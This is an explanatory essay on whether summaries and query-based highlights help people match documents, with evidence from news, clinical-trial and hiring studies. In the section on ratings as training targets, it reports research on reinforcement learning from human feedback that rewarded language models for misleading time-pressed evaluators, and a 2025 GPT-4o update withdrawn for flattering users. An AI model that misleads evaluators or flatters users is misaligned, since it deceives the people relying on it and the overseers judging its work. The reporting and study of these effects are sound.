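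Dell and colleagues tested politeness more directly in *"Yours is Better!"* (2012). In 450 interviews in Bangalore, people compared two versions of a piece of technology. They were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a version if they believed the interviewer had made it, even when the two were identical. The effect doubled when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator.

Politeness probably had less effect in the news experiment, where people filled in an online form for a stranger. It might have mattered more for the eight physicians, some of whom had joined through referrals from other participants. But the physicians rated only 65.5% of the summaries as relevant and only 62.1% as good at bringing out ambiguous or contradictory information, which suggests they were not just trying to please.

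### When ratings become a training target

A misleading rating does limited harm if it only appears in a report, but it can do more harm if a developer trains a program to earn high ratings. OpenAI trained a summarizer this way in 2020, using people's preferences.

A simple model shows the problem. Suppose a summary's rating is u + a, where u is how useful the summary really is and a is its appeal, meaning everything else that readers like, such as a smooth and confident style. If u and a vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution, then picking summaries with high ratings raises both. The share of the improvement that is real usefulness is

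var(u) / (var(u) + var(a)).

If usefulness and appeal vary equally, half of the gain in ratings comes from greater usefulness, but only a quarter does if appeal has three times the variance. The share also shrinks as training goes on, because once the easy improvements in usefulness have been made, the program's summaries differ mostly in style.

A useful detail can also make a summary less appealing. A sentence about rising rivers might make a summary of the Calbuco article longer and clumsier. Raters with no query in mind will mark the summary down for it, and training will lead the program to leave out the one fact that a reader needs.

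*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes an experiment that looked for this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people, or a stand-in for people, approve of. Wen and colleagues used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

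After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The result is relevant to matching because these people had a time limit, and an area chair also has only minutes to decide whether to believe what is on the screen.

Later work has weakened this result. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, other researchers who examined the code reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute the general point that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people.

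In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Trials with a small share of users had gone well, and OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the judgment of some expert testers, who had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

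No study seems to have compared a summarizer trained on readers' ratings with one trained on readers' accuracy in a matching task. The danger that ratings pose for matching is therefore an inference from other uses of ratings, but the reasons for it apply at least as strongly to summaries, because readers rarely notice what a summary leaves out.

### What the ratings do measure

Defenders of ratings can reply that speed and accuracy aren't all that matters. Someone who checks sixty reviewers' names in four days may reasonably prefer a tool that makes the job less tiring, even if it doesn't make them faster. People also have to be willing to use a tool before it can help them. Verma and colleagues similarly argue that hospital clinicians won't adopt technology that doesn't reduce their mental burden or save them time.

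There is good evidence that people's ratings reflect how much they use a summary. In the Newsblaster experiment, 5% of people with one-sentence summaries said the summaries had helped more than the articles, compared with 24% of those with Newsblaster's summaries and 43% of those with human-written ones. The share of facts that people cited from summaries rose in the same order. Ratings are a less reliable guide to how well people understand what they read. When Guo and colleagues tested readers of medical summaries, people rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as human-written ones but understood the human-written ones significantly better.

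Programmers' reluctance to work without AI is more persuasive than questionnaire answers, because it affected what they did. One of them compared going back to working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. In METR's May survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and some people named sums larger than their whole pay. But it still suggests that people value these tools for something.

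Comfort is worth less in a matching task, where a reader has to keep looking until they find the deciding detail. An aid that makes the search feel finished can lead them to stop too soon, and the harm then falls on someone else, such as the author whose paper goes to the wrong reviewer. The readers given BERTSum highlights were also no faster. The highlights may have made the work more pleasant, but Kim and colleagues did not ask about effort, so we don't know.

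Part of the trouble is that "helpful" can refer to effort, speed, confidence or results. The workers in METR's survey gave quite different answers about the speed of their work and its value. A reader who calls the highlights helpful may honestly mean that they made the task more comfortable, while the developer thinks the reader means that they improved accuracy.

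## What helps people match documents better than a general summary?

Highlights help more when they depend on the query. In the 2023 news experiment, readers chose more accurately and finished sooner when the highlights showed where each article dealt with each sentence of the query. Doctors matching patients to clinical trials have worked much faster, with no clear loss of accuracy, when a program compared the patient with each trial's requirements. But similar highlights have made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

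### How the two successful methods work

Kim and colleagues designed two programs, Co-occurrence and Semantic, which differ only in how they measure similarity. Both work in four steps:

1. The program compares each sentence of the query with every sentence of an article and picks the three most similar.
2. It highlights those three in a colour that stands for that sentence of the query. In the Calbuco question, pink stood for the first sentence, blue for the second and yellow for the third.
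3. The more similar the sentence, the darker the shade.
4. Phrases that also appear word for word in the query get the darkest shade of all.

The third sentence of the Calbuco query, about the rivers, has 17 words. The matching sentence in the correct article has 21 words and gives the same facts in a different order, with the residents first, then the rivers, then the flows.

Co-occurrence measures similarity by the F1 score of ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The two sentences have ten words in common, but the longest series in the same order is only four words: "residents", "evacuated", "as" and "a". This gives a score of 2 × 4 / (17 + 21), or 0.21, which is low but higher than the score of any other sentence that Kim and colleagues print from the article. The next highest, an eyewitness's remark about a mushroom cloud, scores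 0.15 because it contains "to", "of" and "to" in the right order. Co-occurrence therefore finds the right sentence by a fairly small margin.

Semantic uses the same cosine measure as the affinity scores but compares single sentences, with vectors from a language model called Sentence-BERT. It can match "a preventive measure" with "a precaution", which means much the same, although the phrases share only the word "a". The order of the facts also matters less, and "river levels" and "volcanic flows" end up in the darkest yellow either way.

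Neither of the other two articles mentions the rivers, but the programs still colour up to three sentences yellow in each, because they always pick the best matches available. Readers have to notice that these sentences are paler or about something else. With the three articles side by side, they can at least compare the yellow sentences directly.

The successful programs probably saved time by making the text easier to search, since a reader who wanted to know about the rivers could look for yellow and ignore the rest. They can't have saved time mainly by marking less text, because a three-sentence query can produce nine highlighted sentences in each article, more than half of a typical Yarmouk article, while BERTSum highlighted only three. Kim and colleagues warn that so many colours may be impractical in long documents, and suggest showing only the highlights for whatever interests the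 reader at that moment.

### The same score with a different comparison

Co-occurrence uses a ROUGE score to find sentences in the article that share wording with the query, the text the reader is trying to match. BERTSum also learned from ROUGE, but its training rewarded sentences that shared wording with a human summary of the article. Counting shared words is crude, but it helped readers when the program compared the article with the query.

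Using the query to choose highlights may not explain all of the improvement, because the highlights also differed in number, colour and shading. No group saw query-based highlights in a single colour, or a general summary in several, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of sentences and how much from their appearance.

### Did the questions favour these methods?

The hard questions suited programs that search for the query's content, because Kim and colleagues had written the deciding detail into the query where necessary. In the Calbuco question, this detail had its own sentence and kept some of the article's wording, so a program that searches each article for each sentence of the query would almost certainly find it.

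A query must contain some clue to the right candidate for anyone to choose, but in real queries the clue is seldom obvious. Suppose a submitted paper proves that a new way of training neural networks always settles on an answer. The best reviewer might be a control engineer who has used the same mathematics for years under different names. The engineer's papers never mention neural networks, so the area chair has to work out the connection. Highlighting similar sentences might even favour a weaker reviewer who shares the submission's vocabulary.

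A fairer test would use real, unedited submissions and include matches that can't be found from any single sentence. The correct answers would have to come from a source other than the text, such as reviewers reporting how well they could judge a paper after reading it. Semantic highlights might still help by bringing related work together, but we shouldn't expect the 12-point gain seen in the news experiment.

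### Query-focused summaries in search results

Choosing sentences to suit the query is a much older idea than these programs. In Tombros and Sanderson's 1998 search experiment, query-focused summaries worked better than each article's title and first few sentences. But the summaries were often longer. After someone raised this at a symposium, the researchers repeated the title-and-first-sentences condition with as many sentences as the summaries had.

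| | Query-focused summary | Title and first few sentences | Opening, same number of sentences as summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 65.6% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Precision | 55.3% | 44.3% | 44.6% |
| Articles examined in five minutes | 22.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Share of articles opened in full | 1.3% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| Helpfulness, from 1 (most) to 5 (least) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Recall here counts only the articles that a person examined. The extra text made almost no difference to recall or precision, so the advantage in accuracy seems to come from fitting the summary to the query. When both kinds of summary had the same amount of text, people still judged articles better with the query-focused one, but the advantage in speed disappeared and they got through about as many articles with either kind.

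Query-focused summaries also made it easier for people to recognize when none of the articles they examined was relevant. People with these summaries wrongly marked at least one article as relevant in four of eight such cases, compared with eight of nine for people who saw the title and first few sentences.

Readers rated the query-focused summaries as more helpful, and this time their opinions matched their results, because these summaries also made them more accurate. Perhaps they could tell because they saw their search words in context, and because opening an article is a noticeable nuisance.

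Each group had only ten people, and the repeated condition took place after the original experiment, so its participants may have differed from the original ones. The task was also in one respect easier than a hard matching question, because people could mark any number of articles as relevant and didn't have to choose between them.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

The best recent evidence comes from medicine, where doctors match a patient's notes (the query) to clinical trials (the candidates). Each trial publishes a list of criteria, such as a type of cancer or a limit on earlier treatment, so a program can be told in advance which details matter, whereas someone matching papers to reviewers has no such list.

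*Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TrialGPT, a system built on GPT-4. For each criterion, TrialGPT points to the relevant sentences in the patient's notes, explains how they relate to the criterion, and decides whether the patient meets it. It then combines these decisions into a score for each trial. When three physicians checked 1,015 of its decisions, 87.3% were correct, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for the physicians' individual judgments.

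Two doctors then tried TrialGPT on six patients and six cancer trials. For each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor had TrialGPT's output and the other did not, and each doctor had it for half of the pairs. TrialGPT cut the average screening time by 42.6%. The doctors' accuracy was 97.2% with it and 91.7% without it (35 and 33 correct answers out of 36), but this difference was not significant. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026), a review, points out that nobody had yet shown such time savings in routine work at trial sites.

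*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence, with a larger study of a new version, TrialGPT 2.0. Two clinicians each compared the same 100 cancer patients with nine trials per patient, and each had TrialGPT 2.0's help for a different half of the patients.

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with TrialGPT 2.0 | TrialGPT 2.0 alone |
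|---|---|---|---|
| Screening time per patient | 129.8 seconds | 58.4 seconds | |
| Agreement with reference answers | 94.2% | 94.0% | 89.0% |
| Severe errors in 900 pairings | 16 | 5 | 11 |

With help, clinicians made fewer severe errors, which meant highly recommending a poorly suited trial or rejecting one that deserved a high recommendation. Their overall agreement with the reference answers did not change. The 55% time saving covers only deciding about the trials, not reading the patient's notes, so the percentage saved on the whole job would be smaller.

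The gap between 94% and 89% agreement probably overstates how much the clinicians added. The reference answers were a consensus of three human judgments per pairing, and two of those were the assisted and unassisted judgments that the study was testing. The clinicians, unlike the program, were therefore partly compared with their own judgments.

Users did not seem to notice much of a time saving. In a separate survey by Fang and colleagues, which seems to have had 13 respondents, satisfaction averaged 4.54 out of 5, but perceived efficiency averaged 3.85, the lowest of the eight ratings. Some respondents worked in other settings, where the saving may have been smaller.

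### Screening whole records

When staff have to search a patient's complete record, the time saving is less certain. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomized study in which research staff collected the facts that decide whether a cancer patient can join a trial. Over 355 patients, staff who had a language model's help were 76.5% accurate, compared with 71.1% for unaided staff, and they were also more accurate than the model alone. But they took almost as long per record, 37.4 minutes with help and 37.8 without. In some parts of the task, staff tended to accept the model's mistakes, which limited the gain in accuracy.

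Clinical Trials Arena reported that in an early analysis of the same study, after 74 patients, the median review was shorter with the model's help. The final figures are averages rather than medians, so a few very long reviews may explain part of the difference between the early and final results. Even so, the difference is a reason to be cautious about time savings measured in small studies, including the first TrialGPT test, which had two doctors.

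TrialGPT 2.0 saved much more time because the notes in its timed test averaged only 325 words and the clinicians only had to put each trial into a category. Staff in the Winship study had to find facts scattered through much longer records, and checking a model's answer can mean repeating much of the search.

Screening tools can also help find people whom busy staff would miss. A randomized trial at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital system, compared a tool called RECTIFIER with manual screening to find patients eligible for a heart failure study. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*, RECTIFIER found 458 eligible patients among 2,242, while manual screening found 284 among 2,234. Thirty-five patients in the RECTIFIER group enrolled, compared with 19 in the manual group. Those numbers are small, but enrolment matters more than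 reading speed or how useful staff found the tool.

In hiring, employers may gain more from new information about candidates than from a clearer presentation of their résumés. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which employers chose finalists for a job. Finalists chosen using information from an AI interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. An interview can reveal things that aren't in a résumé, so no summary or highlighting of the résumé could show them.

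### When the highlighted answer is wrong

Highlights that link two texts can make a wrong match look well supported. The 2025 paper *HoT* tests this with answers from language models. The model repeats the question with its key facts marked, then marks the same facts where the answer uses them. Matching colours link each fact to the part of the answer that depends on it, much as the colours in the news experiment linked an article to the query.

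In the experiment, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw only highlighted answers, while others saw the same answers without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Students correct when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
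| Students correct when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. The evidence that highlights hurt students on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they help on right ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported variation between students implies a rough 95% interval of 4 to 30 points for the loss on wrong answers. For right answers, the interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 18.

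People check a model's answers to catch its errors, and the highlights made them worse at that. The paper argues that highlights would still improve accuracy overall because models are usually right. By its figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, students would judge about 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. Both are lower than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer without reading it.

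This matters for area chairs, who often check a reviewer the software has already chosen. Semantic highlights would show them the passages that best support that choice, even if the match is weak. Readers in the news experiment had some protection because they saw the same kind of highlights on two competing articles. A tool for area chairs could show the next-best reviewers beside the one it proposes, although nobody seems to have tested whether this prevents the problem.

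### What is left for the person?

Models can now handle much of the search for stated facts. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (2026) reports that the RECTIFIER system's accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 100% across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff. Its largest reported advantage was in recognizing symptomatic heart failure. A person who only looks up whether a patient meets a stated criterion may add little to such a system.

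Choosing which of several possible matches to pursue is harder. Fang and colleagues studied this at a hospital in Chicago, where a group of specialists meets to discuss cancer patients' treatment. Between February and July 2026, TrialGPT 2.0 and the hospital's staff separately looked for clinical trials for 27 patients, and the specialists then chose from both lists.

Of the 54 trials the specialists finally recommended, the program alone had found 37, staff alone had found 9, and both had found 8. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

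However, the specialists recommended only 45 of the 339 trials the program proposed, although they judged the patient eligible for all but 12. They turned down trials for which the patient was eligible because, for example, the patient was too frail for intensive treatment or standard care was a better choice. Sometimes their question was about diagnosis, so a treatment trial didn't help.

The program also applied some rules too literally. It excluded one patient from a trial for previously untreated patients because the record showed chemotherapy. The specialists realized that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the tumour was effectively untreated and the purpose of the exclusion rule did not apply.

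A person may also need to look beyond the program's list, because even good highlights on the ten suggestions can't help a doctor find a trial that isn't among them. Fang and colleagues built a test from 126 invented patients, each written with a particular trial in mind. TrialGPT 2.0 put that trial in its top ten 70% of the time, compared with 43% for ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and 21% for Gemini-3.5 Flash. Stronger general models have come out since.

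Some cases also lack information that either a person or a machine would need. Kern (2026) notes in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* that matching systems often send such cases to staff for manual review, which delays the decision. Kern's system is meant to settle them during screening instead, but so far the evidence comes only from invented cases.

People can also change who gets chosen, even when software can fill the list without them. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared lists of job candidates on a real recruitment platform. Lists by human recruiters were fairer to men and women than lists by the matching software alone, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. An aid that helps recruiters decide faster could therefore make the lists less fair if they deliberate less as a result.
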